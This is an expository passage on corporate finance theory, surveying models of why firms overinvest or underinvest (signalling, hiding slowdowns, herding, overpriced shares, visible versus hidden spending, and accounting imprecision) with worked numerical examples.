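The published version of the paper on employees, *Firm Investment and Stakeholder Choices* (Almazan, Chen and Titman, 2017), examines when such a commitment is worthwhile. The firm's owner knows whether its prospects are good or ordinary, but the employees don't. They receive a share of the output and work harder if they think the firm is likely to succeed, so the owner invests more to encourage them. This owner doesn't care about today's share price, so firms can overspend on visible projects even without a short horizon.

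In the 2010 draft, overspending is greatest when good prospects make the firm about 15% more productive than ordinary ones. Its formula implies that a firm with good prospects then invests about 30% too much. If good prospects make the firm more than 84% more productive, the firm doesn't overspend, because an ordinary firm would not want to copy such a large investment.

A fixed budget prevents overspending for show, but it also prevents the firm from using what its executives know. The firm will invest too much if prospects turn out to be ordinary and too little if they are good. Whether a fixed budget is better than letting executives decide depends on how much prospects vary. The following table applies the draft's formulas to a firm that is equally likely to have ordinary or good prospects, and shows how much expected value it loses compared with a firm whose employees know everything.

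| Productivity advantage of good prospects | Loss from signalling | Loss from a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 19.5% |

A fixed budget is therefore most useful to firms whose prospects don't vary much. It also works better when good prospects are likely, because the budget will usually be close to the right amount. Almazan and colleagues expect more rigid budgets in industries where growth is likely.

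Almazan and colleagues suggest that a limit on spending could serve the same purpose as a fixed amount, since both kinds of firm would spend up to it. They cite a 1986 study by Ross in which six of twelve firms used fixed capital budgets. This finding fits the theory, but firms might also fix budgets for a simpler reason, such as to stop divisions from asking for too much.

The commitment to a budget has to hold after the executives learn the firm's prospects. Executives at a strong firm would then want to exceed the budget, and if they could do so freely, outsiders would again infer the firm's prospects from its spending. The paper assumes that the owner can make a binding commitment.

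A board that wants to keep investment flexible can set a higher hurdle rate instead. In Stein's model, a short horizon leads to a high hurdle rate, which makes managers turn down good hidden projects. In the draft, the board raises the rate on purpose to offset the executive's urge to overspend. A single higher rate reduces overspending when prospects are good, but causes some underinvestment when they are ordinary.

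The board could in theory restore the efficient level of investment by setting a higher rate for larger investments, but executives might get around the rule, for instance by presenting one large project as several small ones. Debt has a similar effect to a single higher rate because lenders take part of the gain from extra investment, so a weak firm has less reason to imitate a strong one.

Some firms may also be able to send a believable message by how they divide their spending. Executives who run two divisions want employees to think both have excellent prospects, but they have no reason to lie about which is better. If they give one division much more money, employees can believe that its prospects are better, and the firm doesn't have to overspend on both. Almazan and colleagues present this as a possible advantage of conglomerates.

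### Changing how managers are paid

Longer-run pay deals with the problem more directly, because it lowers w. In *Stock-Based Incentive Compensation and Investment Behavior*, Bizjak, Brickley and Coles (1993) study managers who worry too much about the current share price and use observable investments to influence the market's view of the firm. They find that shareholders can get these managers to invest the right amount by tying pay to a suitable balance of current and future share prices.

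The balance between rewarding short-term and long-term returns should depend on how much managers know that shareholders don't, and on how long that gap lasts. Where the gap is large and persistent, Bizjak and colleagues expect firms to prefer contracts that reward returns over a longer period. Their data and other published results are generally consistent with this.

A moderate change in pay could considerably reduce the loss from overspending. In Jiang's example, lowering w from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts it by about two thirds.

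Bizjak and colleagues also find that managers who try to impress the market with visible investment may spend too little instead of too much. Which they do probably depends on whether stronger or weaker firms would invest more if investors knew everything. In Jiang and Zhu's examples, stronger firms would invest more, so higher spending is good news. But if a company's existing factories are in better condition than outsiders realise, it needs fewer new ones. Low spending would then be the good sign, and a manager with a short horizon might put off building a factory the company needs.

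Tying the manager's pay more to the long run would help in that case too, because the manager would gain less from how investors interpret the spending. It would also reduce cuts to hidden projects, which a fixed budget for visible projects does not prevent.

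## Other ways short horizons lead to overspending

Firms can also overspend for reasons other than signalling how productive they are. A manager may invest to hide bad news, exaggerate a project's prospects to get a bigger budget, copy another firm's decision or take advantage of overpriced shares. Hiding bad news and exploiting overpriced shares pay off only for someone who will soon sell shares, so both depend on w. Managers may exaggerate or copy even if w is zero.

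### Investing to hide a slowdown

*Stock-Based Compensation and CEO (Dis)Incentives* (Benmelech, Kandel and Veronesi, 2010) models a fast-growing company whose opportunities at some point start to grow more slowly. The chief executive notices the slowdown, but shareholders don't. They also can't see how much the company invests, so they judge the company by its dividends. The chief executive receives new shares continually and sells them at once, so his pay always depends on the current share price.

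Under the paper's main assumptions, the company has $100 million of capital, which earns 16% a year. The amount of capital it can use profitably had been growing by 7% a year but now grows by only 1%, and any capital beyond that amount earns nothing. Capital wears out at 1% a year, and shareholders require a return of 8%.

The company earns $16 million a year. While it was growing quickly, it invested $8 million and paid out the rest. Now it needs to invest only $2 million, so it should raise the dividend to $14 million. But that would reveal that growth has slowed. If investors had full information about the company shortly before, for instance because it had just gone public, its market value would fall from $265 million to $200 million.

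The chief executive can avoid the fall by paying a dividend of $8 million that rises by 7% a year, as investors expect from a fast-growing company. At first, this leaves about $6 million a year that the company has no good use for. The chief executive puts the money into projects that lose value, as a reserve for later dividends.

With these numbers, the company in the model has too much capital for about 16 years. The excess peaks at about $30 million in the ninth year, then shrinks as the dividend outgrows profits. Once the excess is gone, the chief executive gives up good projects to keep paying the dividend, much as Stein's managers cut hidden investment to raise earnings. About a year later, the company runs short of cash and has to raise new capital, so everyone learns the truth. Its market value falls 59%, from $554 million to $226 million.

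Investors know that some companies do this and allow for it in the share price, but they can't tell which companies have slowed. Most of the final fall in the share price corrects earlier overpricing. The waste is much smaller. Valued at the time of the slowdown, it costs the owners about $16 million of the $200 million the company was then worth.

The pretence lasts so long partly because shareholders in the model see only dividends, while real investors have other clues. But Benmelech and colleagues point out that a real chief executive could also blame a low dividend on temporary bad luck.

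Shareholders may still want to pay the chief executive in stock. A fixed salary would give him no reason to hide the slowdown, but also no reason to work hard at postponing it. In the example, hard work increases the average time before the slowdown from two years to 15. The company is initially worth $265 million if it pays in stock and $212 million if it pays a fixed salary. It would be worth $278 million if the chief executive both worked hard and told the truth.

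Making the chief executive wait for shares to vest does little to help, because after a few years shares from earlier awards are always vesting and he still sells at today's price. The company could instead set aside the cash value of each award and pay it later only if he had not misled shareholders, but in the example the delay would have to be about 12 years. Stock options make the problem worse, because admitting the slowdown could leave them worthless. A rule that reclaims pay when the share price falls also backfires, because telling the truth makes the price fall.

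Benmelech and colleagues recommend combining stock with a bonus tied to the cash the company pays out. The bonus rises when the chief executive stops investing and returns money to shareholders, partly offsetting the loss on the stock. A generous severance package could do the same. They find that stock should generally be less than 40% of the total, and even less at fast-growing companies.

### Exaggerating prospects in a new industry

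Kumar and Langberg (2011), in *Information Manipulation, Rational Exuberance and Investment Booms*, ask how an investment boom can last when investors are rational. Firms enter a new industry one at a time. Each manager learns whether the firm is strong or weak and reports this to investors, who decide how much to invest. Managers enjoy running bigger firms, and this, rather than the share price, tempts those at weak firms to claim that their firms are strong.

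Investors could get an honest report by paying a weak firm's manager enough to make up for the smaller budget. They can't credibly discourage exaggeration by promising to invest less after a good report, because someone could buy the firm and invest the profitable amount. Investors therefore accept some exaggeration when paying for honesty would cost too much.

Suppose 80% of firms are strong in a good industry and 40% in a bad one. Investors initially think the industry is equally likely to be good or bad, so they expect 60% of firms to be strong. Each good report raises their estimate. They then invest more in the next firm that gives a good report, which makes it more expensive to persuade a weak firm's manager to be honest. If persuading managers stops being worthwhile when the estimate reaches 75%, nearly every weak firm will exaggerate as the estimate approaches that level. Investors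 then learn almost nothing from further good reports, and their estimate stays just below 75%.

With these numbers, Kumar and Langberg's formula gives a one in seven chance that investors in a bad industry never discover the truth. In their own example the chance is 13.4%.

If strong firms are twice as productive as weak ones, a weak firm gets about three times the investment it should. A strong firm gets about 23% too little, because investors can't tell it from a weak one. Total investment is about 39% above the first best in a bad industry, but about 10% below it in a good one, where investors also get stuck near 75%. The published version of the paper, *Information manipulation and rational investment booms and busts* (Kumar and Langberg, 2013), covers both errors and shows that a few bad reports can cause a sharp and lasting fall in investment when managers have less to gain from exaggerating.

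In Kumar and Langberg's model, investors know how often managers exaggerate but not which ones do, so they can't simply correct for the exaggeration as investors in Stein's model can.

In the working paper, the boom can last indefinitely because no firm's results arrive until the end. In the published version, investors may eventually learn the truth if they can see earlier firms' output, though they still invest the wrong amounts in the meantime. The theory therefore fits industries where results take years to appear. Kumar and Langberg's main example is the telecommunications boom of 1996–2000, which left a glut of fibre-optic capacity. They cite an argument that false reports of internet traffic by the telephone company WorldCom encouraged other firms to overbuild.

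### Copying other managers

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers may ignore their own information and copy one another's investments to protect their reputations with future employers. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) presents a simple version of this argument that is easy to illustrate with numbers.

Managers A and B each privately forecast whether a type of project will succeed. Before any forecast, the chance of success is 50%. Half of all managers are able, but nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which ones. An able manager's forecast is right 80% of the time, while any other manager's is right only half the time. Two able managers always make the same forecast because they see the same evidence. A decides first, and B sees A's decision before deciding. Employers later see both decisions and how the project turned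 out.

Suppose A's forecast is good and A invests, but B's forecast is bad. The forecasts cancel out, so B thinks the chance of success is 50%. If B declines to invest, employers conclude that the forecasts differed, so A and B can't both be able. On average, they then put the chance that B is able at 33%. If B invests and employers assume this reflects a good forecast, they put that chance at 56%.

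B therefore invests regardless of the forecast. Employers realise this and learn nothing about B from the decision, so their estimate stays at 50%, which is still better for B than 33%.

B may even approve a project that B expects to lose money. For example, a project might bring in $100 million if it succeeds and cost $120 million if it fails. A thinks the chance of success is 65%, so A expects a gain of $23 million. B invests even though B expects a loss of $10 million.

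Copying can also spread underinvestment. If A turns the project down, B does too, even if B's forecast is good. Whether an industry spends too much or too little may depend on what the first few managers happened to believe.

Scharfstein and Stein thought managers would copy only if able managers tended to make the same mistakes. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000), a comment on the original paper, shows that this is true only in the special case where a manager's forecast gives no clue to the manager's own ability. In general, managers may copy even if their forecasts are independent, and if enough of them decide one after another, copying is certain to start eventually.

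Copying does not always mean that managers are protecting their reputations. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that people investing their own money would also copy others once enough earlier decisions pointed the same way, because those decisions contain information.

Managers who care about today's share price may follow the market instead of one another. Brandenburger and Polak show that such managers may choose what investors already favour, even if their own better information supports a different choice. This can happen even when many well-informed firms face a similar decision, and it wastes more information than copying among firms that maximise profits.

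### Investing because shares are overpriced

In *Imperfect Financial Markets and Investment Inefficiencies*, Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski (2023) study owners who choose how much to invest and then sell a fraction w of their shares. Investors see the investment and know as much about its prospects as the owners did when they made it, so the owners have nothing to signal. In Jiang's models, such owners would choose the first-best level of investment, but Albagli and colleagues do not assume that the share price is right on average.

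In their model, each informed trader has some private information about the firm but can buy only a limited number of shares. Other people trade for unrelated reasons. The price settles at the valuation of the informed trader who is only just willing to buy. That trader has unusually favourable information when demand is strong and unusually unfavourable information when it is weak, so the price swings too far in both directions.

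These swings cancel out on average if the firm's possible gains and losses are symmetrical. If the firm has a small chance of a very large gain, the upward swings are bigger, so its shares are overpriced on average. If the main risk is a rare disaster, they are underpriced on average.

Let Δ be the percentage by which the market overstates the expected return on investment. The owners sell a fraction w of the shares at the market's valuation and keep the rest, so they treat each unit of investment as worth 1 + wΔ times its true return. They expand until the cost of the last unit has risen by the same factor. If each 1% increase in investment raises that cost by about χ%, then

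investment ÷ first best = (1 + wΔ)^(1/χ)

A low χ means investment is easy to scale up. In Zhu's model, where an investment of I costs I²/2, χ is 1. In the following table, w = 0.5 and the market misjudges the return by 10%.

| χ | Investment relative to first best, overpriced firm | Net gain lost | Investment relative to first best, underpriced firm | Net gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.25% | 0.95 | 0.25% |
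| 0.1 | 1.63 | 19% | 0.60 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 2.65 | 100% | 0.36 | 28% |

A small pricing error does little harm when investment is hard to scale up, but it can eliminate the whole gain when scaling is easy. If χ is below wΔ (0.05 here), the owners of an overpriced firm knowingly make an investment that loses money overall, because they recover more than the loss from the buyers of their shares. An underpriced firm never loses more than the gain it could have made.

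Albagli and colleagues suggest that firms with mostly intangible assets can expand more easily than those that must spend years building plants. They name finance as an industry that combines easy expansion with upside risk, which arises because limited liability protects shareholders from the worst losses on borrowed money.

The table treats each firm in isolation. If every firm overinvests, total dividends fall, and so does the total amount savers will pay for shares. This weakens the owners' incentive to overinvest. With w at 0.5, even firms that could expand at almost constant cost would invest only about 1.65 times the first best. For firms with mainly downside risk, the same feedback makes underinvestment worse, with no comparable limit.

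### Telling these causes apart from signalling

A large investment that turns out badly could have any of these causes, so researchers need to know which firms overspent, when, and what happened afterwards.

| Cause | Who overspends | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Strong firms, and often weaker ones too | After managers learn their prospects but before investors do | The share price rises when the firm invests, and later results support it |
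| Hiding a slowdown | Firms whose growth has already slowed | While dividends keep growing at the old rate | A cash shortage and a sudden fall in the share price |
| Exaggerating prospects | Weak firms in a new industry | Before the industry's results are known | Excess capacity across the industry |
| Copying | Firms that decide after others have invested | Soon after those investments | Firms succeed or fail together |
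| Overpriced shares | Firms with upside risk that can expand easily | Before owners sell shares | Low average returns for the buyers |

A fall in the share price doesn't by itself show that a firm was hiding a slowdown. In the example from Benmelech and colleagues, the price would fall by an average of 28% when growth slowed, even if investors had always known the truth. Stronger evidence would be that the firm kept investing after its opportunities dried up, then cut good projects shortly before the fall.

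A change in disclosure rules could help distinguish hiding from signalling. If firms had to publish investment figures they had previously kept private, those hiding a slowdown would find it harder to conceal it, so their overspending should fall. Firms that want to signal their strength could start doing so, and their spending should rise.

In the models of signalling and of hidden slowdowns, investors pay a fair price on average, so low average returns point to overpriced shares instead. Albagli and colleagues cite a finding that the shares that analysts disagree about most earn 0.62 percentage points a month less than those they disagree about least. This fits their account of pricing, but it doesn't show that the firms invested too much.

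Copying is probably the hardest to identify because firms in the same industry often face the same opportunities and so invest at the same time. To show that managers copied others to protect their reputations, researchers would need evidence of what the managers privately believed, such as unfavorable internal forecasts for the investment.

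## When visible spending displaces hidden spending

A firm can overspend on one project and underspend on another without either mistake causing the other. Investors in a single company can easily have both of the gaps in knowledge that Bebchuk and Stole describe. For example, a manufacturer might overspend on a factory that investors can see and underspend on client service that they can't.

Let K be the visible spending and S the hidden spending, each measured by the value it adds in millions of dollars. Before costs, the firm is worth r + K + S, where r = 1 is its productivity. If the costs are K²/2 and S²/2, the first best is K = S = 1. When w is 0.5, signalling raises K to 1.366, as in the earlier example, and the firm cuts S to 1 − w, or 0.5, because S is hidden. Shrinking the factory to its efficient size, K = 1, would leave S at 0.5, because neither the value nor the cost of S depends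 on K.

A rise in visible spending can cause a fall in hidden spending, an effect called crowding out, only if the two are linked. For example, the two kinds of work might need the same engineers or machines, or compete for the manager's attention. Without evidence of such a link, a company that spends heavily on visible projects and little on hidden ones may be making two separate mistakes.

### Sharing staff and equipment

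The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real company. Add a term to the costs, so that they become

K²/2 + S²/2 + λKS

The number λ measures how much each kind of work raises the cost of the other. If λ is 0.3, one more unit of K adds 0.3 to the cost of the next unit of S. This could happen if both kinds of work need the same engineers and the firm has to pay overtime or hire less suitable people.

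At the first best, the last unit of each kind of work adds as much value as it costs, so K + λS = 1 and S + λK = 1. This gives K = S = 1/(1 + λ), or 0.769 when λ = 0.3.

Now suppose investors know r but can't see S. The manager gets only half the benefit of hidden work, so stops when S + 0.3K = 0.5. Investors understand this. When they see K, they correctly predict that

S = 0.5 − 0.3K

The cut in hidden work frees up engineers, which makes K cheaper. But each extra unit of K leads investors to expect 0.3 less S, which lowers the share price by 0.3. The manager's payoff includes half of that drop, so an extra unit of K is worth 0.85 to the manager instead of 1. In this example the two effects cancel exactly, so K stays at 0.769, while S falls to 0.269.

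If investors don't know r either, the manager also gains from looking productive. If this signalling premium is 0.366 per unit of visible spending K, as in Jiang's example when w is 0.5, an extra unit of K is worth 1.216 to the manager. K then rises to 1.171, and hidden spending S falls to 0.149.

| λ = 0.3 | Visible spending (K) | Hidden spending (S) | Owners' net gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
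| First best | 0.769 | 0.769 | $769,000 |
| S hidden, no premium | 0.769 | 0.269 | $644,000 |
| S hidden, with premium | 1.171 | 0.149 | $571,000 |

Hiding S reduces it by 0.500, and crowding out reduces it by another 0.121, about a fifth of the total fall. The reduction from crowding out equals λ × premium/(1 − λ²), as long as S stays above zero. A stronger link can eliminate hidden work. If λ is 0.6, hiding S cuts it from 0.625 to 0.125, and the same premium then cuts it to zero.

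The 0.121 shortfall in S is a sensible response to a factory that is too big. With K at 1.171, engineers are scarce, and even a manager who cared only about eventual value would choose an S of 0.649, which is 0.121 below the first best. Forcing the firm to restore S to 0.769 without shrinking K would therefore raise S too far.

Holding the premium at 0.366 is a simplification, because the premium depends on how strongly K varies with productivity, and λ changes that. If productivity lowers the cost of K as in Jiang's example, solving for all the variables together gives a premium of about 0.39, K of about 1.20, and crowding out of 0.13.

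Cuts in hidden spending can also cause visible spending to rise. Suppose investors know r but don't change their estimate of S when they see K. The manager then has no reason to limit K, and expands it using the engineers freed by the cut in hidden work. K rises to 0.934 and S falls to 0.220 without any signalling. So when visible spending rises and hidden spending falls, the hidden cut may have come first.

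### When the two kinds of work help each other

Shared resources can also let one kind of work lower the cost of the other. A new factory might come with a testing laboratory that makes it cheaper to solve clients' problems. In that case λ is negative, and the next table repeats the example with λ = −0.3.

| λ = −0.3 | Visible spending (K) | Hidden spending (S) | Owners' net gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
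| First best | 1.429 | 1.429 | $1,429,000 |
| S hidden, no premium | 1.429 | 0.929 | $1,304,000 |
| S hidden, with premium | 1.831 | 1.049 | $1,230,000 |

Hiding S still removes 0.500, but the premium now raises S by 0.121. The owners don't benefit from this. The premium costs them $74,000, the same as when λ was 0.3, because the excess K costs more than the extra S brings in. (If the premium is recalculated, it falls to about 0.27 and raises S by only 0.09.)

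*Should Intangibles Be Measured* (Kanodia, Sapra and Venugopalan, 2004) studies a firm whose visible and hidden investments help each other in a different way. In the version Jiang teaches, the firm's expected profits in each of two periods are proportional to K^α × N^β, where K is tangible investment and N is intangible investment, such as research. More of either makes the other more productive. The manager cares only about the share price after the first period. Investors know how productive the firm is and see K exactly, but not N, which accountants mix with the firm's other expenses.

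A firm with more visible spending (K) has good reason to do more hidden spending (N), so investors treat a large K as a sign of a large N. Visible spending therefore works as a signal here even though investors know the firm's productivity. The manager chooses a ratio of K to N that is 1 + 1/(1 − β) times the efficient ratio, and so always more than double it.

Yet the firm spends too little on both. If α and β are both 0.25, for example, K is 11% below the first best and N is 62% below it. K is too low because it is worth less without enough research to go with it. A company's budget can look heavily tilted towards visible projects even when it isn't overspending on them and spending less on them would further reduce its hidden work.

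### Finding hidden spending by subtraction

A fixed budget links the two kinds of spending directly, since every dollar that goes to the factory is a dollar less for clients. But if the company publishes both its total budget and the cost of the factory, investors may be able to work out how much it spends on clients. Suppose the total is $100 million and the factory takes $70 million. If the company spends money on nothing else, the other $30 million goes to clients, and that spending is no longer hidden.

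Anyone who argues that a fixed budget crowds out hidden work therefore has to explain why outsiders can't work out hidden spending by subtracting visible spending from the budget. Perhaps only people inside the firm know the budget. More often, the budget also covers other costs, such as routine wages, maintenance or waste. If those costs could be anything from $10 million to $25 million, the company in the example might be spending anywhere from $5 million to $20 million on its clients. Investors who saw total spending fall by $1 million couldn't tell whether the company had cut client service or waste.

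In the model of Kanodia and colleagues, investors can't work out intangible spending by subtraction for a similar reason. They see the firm's net cash flow and its tangible investment. Adding the investment back gives them operating profit minus intangible spending, but operating profit varies at random. A low figure could mean that the firm did a lot of research or had a bad year. Even if investors knew exactly how much the firm spent on research, they couldn't tell how much productive research it did, because part of the spending is random and adds nothing productive.

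Separating investment from operating cash flows can help even when the separation is imperfect. *Real effects of separating investment and operating cash flows* (1996) models firms that report only their total cash flow. Share prices then impose a cost on investment beyond what the firm pays for it, which distorts how much it invests. Accounts that give even a noisy measure of each period's performance reduce this extra cost and bring investment closer to the first best.

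In the λ = 0.3 example, successful subtraction would solve most but not all of the problem. If investors could see S and knew what it was worth, the manager would get full credit for it. With the premium on K unchanged, S would rise from 0.149 to 0.649. The loss from hiddenness would disappear, but the crowding out of 0.121 would remain, because the firm would still build too big a factory and still use the same engineers.

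Once investors gave credit for spending on clients, the manager would also be tempted to relabel routine costs as client service, because doing so would raise the share price. Investors would need some way to check what the remaining $30 million bought, as well as the amount.

### Rewarding one task among several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) had studied a similar problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which examines how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks when some are harder to measure than others. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills.

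A reward for one task encourages effort, but it also affects how a worker divides time and attention among tasks. If the tasks compete for attention, a teacher rewarded for test scores gives up more pay by spending an hour on anything else. The employer can't reward the unmeasured task directly, so the only way to encourage it through pay is to reward the measured one less. If work on one task makes the other easier, the employer should reward the measured task more.

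Their formula can be applied to the λ example. If investors measure K exactly, the best reward for each unit of K is its value to the owners minus an allowance for the harm it does to S. The manager already gets half the benefit of S, so the allowance covers the other half:

reward for K = 1 − 0.5λ

When λ is 0.3, the best reward is 0.85. The manager gets this reward when investors know r and predict S from K, because the expected fall in S lowers the share price just enough to discourage excess visible spending. The signalling premium raises the reward to 1.216, which is too high. When λ is −0.3, the best reward is 1.15, and the premium raises it to 1.516, which is also too high.

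In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if a job is worthless without its unmeasured work, the best contract is a fixed fee with no reward for the measured work. They note that contracts for remodelling a home rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, though delays are common and disruptive. They suggest that such a reward would lead the builder to neglect courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail, which the owner can't easily write into a contract. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so their quality is easier to specify, and their contracts often do reward finishing on time.

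A firm could try something similar by not publishing its visible spending. In the λ = 0.3 example, if investors could see neither K nor S, the manager would choose 0.385 of each, and the owners would gain $577,000, slightly more than the $571,000 they gain when K is visible and carries a premium. When λ is −0.3, hiding K would reduce the owners' gain from $1,230,000 to $1,071,000, because the manager would do less of the visible spending that helps the hidden work.

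*The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion about earnings. In its model, reporting earnings more precisely makes share prices more informative but leads managers to cut intangible investment. Investors may therefore be better off with prices that contain no information than with prices that contain only some. The paper mentions that Google declined to give earnings forecasts when it went public, arguing that they would encourage short-termism. Porsche lost its place in a German share index in 2001 because it refused to publish quarterly reports.

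Such a policy is hard to keep. Edmans and colleagues show that a manager who invests and still has high earnings will want to publish them precisely, whatever the firm promised. Investors then assume that silence means low earnings, so everyone ends up disclosing. The same pressure could stop a firm from keeping K private, since a manager with a large factory would want investors to know about it.

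Employers can also give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one worker should do the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and another should do those that are hardest to measure, with weaker rewards. They caution that some tasks can't be separated, such as working quickly and carefully on the same product.

In the λ example, if engineers were the only resource the two kinds of work shared, giving each its own engineers would bring λ to zero. This would end the crowding out but not the underspending, because investors still couldn't see S. If the two teams still shared one executive's limited time, the crowding out might continue too.

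The comparison with pay has limits because an employer can choose how strongly to reward each task, but nobody chooses how strongly the stock market rewards K. Many employers keep rewards weak. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically got no reward for sales or profit. They argue that stronger rewards would lead those managers to neglect the store's long-term value, which is hard to measure. A company's board can also change a manager's bonus or make shares vest later, but it can't make investors ignore what they learn from a factory.

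The formula also reflects only how each task affects the other's cost to the worker. In their model, the formula has the same form whether or not good teaching of basic skills makes creative thinking more valuable to the school. Such effects on value do matter to a manager who keeps some shares, because the manager gains if the firm's eventual value is higher. This is why tangible and intangible investment affect each other in the model of Kanodia and colleagues, even though neither changes the cost of the other.

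### Growth versus margins

Investors can also influence which kind of work gets displaced. In *Growth versus Margins*, Aghion and Stein (2008) consider a manager who divides a fixed amount of effort between increasing sales and improving profit margins, for example by cutting costs. Investors know the total effort and later see both sales and margins. But they don't see how much effort went into either, so they can't find one part by subtracting the other from the total.

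Investors use the results to judge the manager's ability, which affects future profits. Ability shows up most clearly in whatever the manager has been working on, so investors pay more attention to sales if they believe the firm is pursuing growth, and to margins if they believe it is cutting costs. This gives the manager a reason to stick with the strategy investors believe the firm is following.

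Suppose a manager of average ability could add $1 million to profit by working on margins, or $900,000 by working on sales. Working on margins is the efficient choice. But if investors expect growth and the manager secretly switches to margins, profit rises by $100,000 and sales disappoint. With the values Aghion and Stein use in their illustrations, the share price then falls by about $400,000 in total. If w is 0.5, this costs the manager about $200,000, so the manager sticks with growth. If investors had expected the firm to work on margins, the manager would have done so.

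Let q be the profit from working on growth divided by the profit from working on margins. An efficient manager would switch from margins to growth when q passes 1. The table shows the range of q in which the manager follows whichever strategy investors expect.

| Weight on today's price (w) | Range in which either strategy can persist |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.82 to 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.71 to 1.41 |

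The range is even wider if investors look at only one figure at a time. At w = 1, it becomes 0.65 to 1.55, because managers get no credit for improving the figure investors ignore.

Over time, this can make firms change priorities abruptly. As a growing company runs out of new customers, it should gradually shift effort from growth to margins. Instead, its manager pursues growth for too long, then switches entirely to margins. The firm may then neglect growth until unmet demand builds up, and switch back.

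Aghion and Stein see this pattern in Amazon. In the company's 2001 annual report, Jeff Bezos wrote that Amazon had focused on growth for four years, then almost exclusively on lowering costs for almost two years, before it could balance both. During the growth years, analysts valued Amazon almost entirely on measures of growth. They gave much more weight to costs and profits once the company began cutting costs. This fits the theory, but Amazon may also have chosen the best strategy at each stage, and analysts may have followed its lead.

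Announcing the strategy wouldn't solve the problem. A manager who privately expected a good year for sales would announce a growth strategy to get more credit for them, even when the firm needed to work on its margins instead.

In the λ example, the premium always favours visible spending, so hidden work loses whenever the two compete. In Aghion and Stein's model, investors eventually see the results of both kinds of work, and the firm neglects whichever kind they expect it to neglect. To test the theory, Aghion and Stein suggest estimating how strongly share prices in an industry respond to sales growth and to margins, then checking whether firms change strategy when those responses change. The connection should be stronger where managers care more about today's share price. If it were equally strong at private firms, or where managers hold large stakes they can't easily sell, investors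 would probably be following firms' strategies rather than influencing them. Aghion and Stein knew of no study that had tested this when they wrote.

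## What changes when spending is measured imprecisely

Company accounts usually give investors a rough idea of how much a firm has invested. Liang (2019), in *How Much Value Does Accounting Imprecision Enhance?*, gives the example of new plant and equipment, where accountants must judge how much set-up work, land improvement and interest to include in the cost. These judgements introduce errors into the published figure. Kanodia, Singh and Spero (2005), in *Imprecision in Accounting Measurement*, found that a limited amount of such error can make a firm more valuable.

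Liang sets out their model in a simple form. The manager learns the firm's productivity, θ, and invests an amount k. This brings a short-term profit of θk − ck²/2, where c determines how quickly costs rise, and a later profit of γθk. The current owners collect the short-term profit and then sell the whole firm. Before the sale, the firm publishes a report equal to k plus a random error, which the manager can't influence. The buyers pay a price P equal to the later profit they expect, so the manager maximises

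θk − ck²/2 + P

The owners pay the full cost of investing but receive the later profit only through the price, so w is 1 for that part of the return.

### Three benchmarks

If investors know both θ and k, the price is γθk. One more unit of investment brings in θ now, adds γθ to the sale price, and costs ck. The manager therefore chooses the first-best investment, k = (1 + γ)θ/c.

Now suppose investors know θ but the report contains errors. Because they know θ, they can work out how much the manager will invest. If the report shows a different amount, they attribute the difference to error and ignore it. Extra investment then has no effect on the price, so the manager considers only the short-term profit and chooses k = θ/c. Even a tiny error has this effect, because investors are certain about what the manager will do.

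In the third case, the report is exact but investors don't know the firm's productivity, θ. As in Jiang's example, they expect every firm to invest B times its productivity, so they infer that θ is k/B and set the price at γk²/B. One more unit of investment raises this price by 2γk/B, which equals 2γθ if investors' belief is right. Half of the increase is the value of the extra unit, and the other half is the signalling premium. The manager therefore chooses k = (1 + 2γ)θ/c.

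The table compares the three cases when γ = 1.

| What investors know | Investment | Relative to first best | Share of possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and the exact amount | (1 + γ)θ/c | 1 | 0% |
| Productivity, with a noisy report of the amount | θ/c | 0.5 | 25% |
| The exact amount but not productivity | (1 + 2γ)θ/c | 1.5 | 25% |

If the owners sold only a fraction w of the firm, investment would be 1 − w/2 times the first-best level in the second case and 1 + w/2 times that level in the third.

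A firm that publishes no report also invests θ/c, because the price can't respond to its spending. If it starts publishing exact figures while investors still don't know how productive the spending is, its investment rises from half the first-best level to one and a half times that level, and the owners are no better off.

### How errors can raise value

When investors know neither θ nor exactly how much the firm invested, a high report could mean that the firm is very productive or that the accountants overstated the amount. Investors therefore respond to the report, but less strongly than if it were exact.

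Let β be the share of the variance in reports that comes from real differences in investment. The rest comes from errors. If productivity and the errors both follow a normal distribution, and average productivity is zero, the price is a constant plus γβ²/B times the square of the report. The manager then chooses

k = (1 + 2γβ²)θ/c

When β = 1, investment is the same as in the exact-report case, and as β approaches zero, investment approaches θ/c. Investment is at the first best when β² = 1/2, or β ≈ 0.71. At that point, errors account for about 29% of the variance in reports, whatever the values of γ and c.

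The following table shows the model's solution for γ = 1. It expresses measurement error as the ratio of its standard deviation to that of first-best investment.

| Size of errors | Investment relative to first best | Share of possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 1.44 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 1.24 | 6% |
| 0.64 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 1.00 | 0.56 | 20% |

Small measurement errors have little effect on investment, but as the errors grow, investment drops quickly. When firms respond less to their own productivity, their spending varies less from firm to firm, so errors account for more of the variation in reports. Investors then pay less attention to the reports, which gives firms even less reason to invest.

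The best size of measurement error is proportional to the spread of productivity among firms that look alike to investors. If managers know little that investors don't, accounts should be very precise. Larger errors become useful when managers know much more, because investors then infer more from an exact figure.

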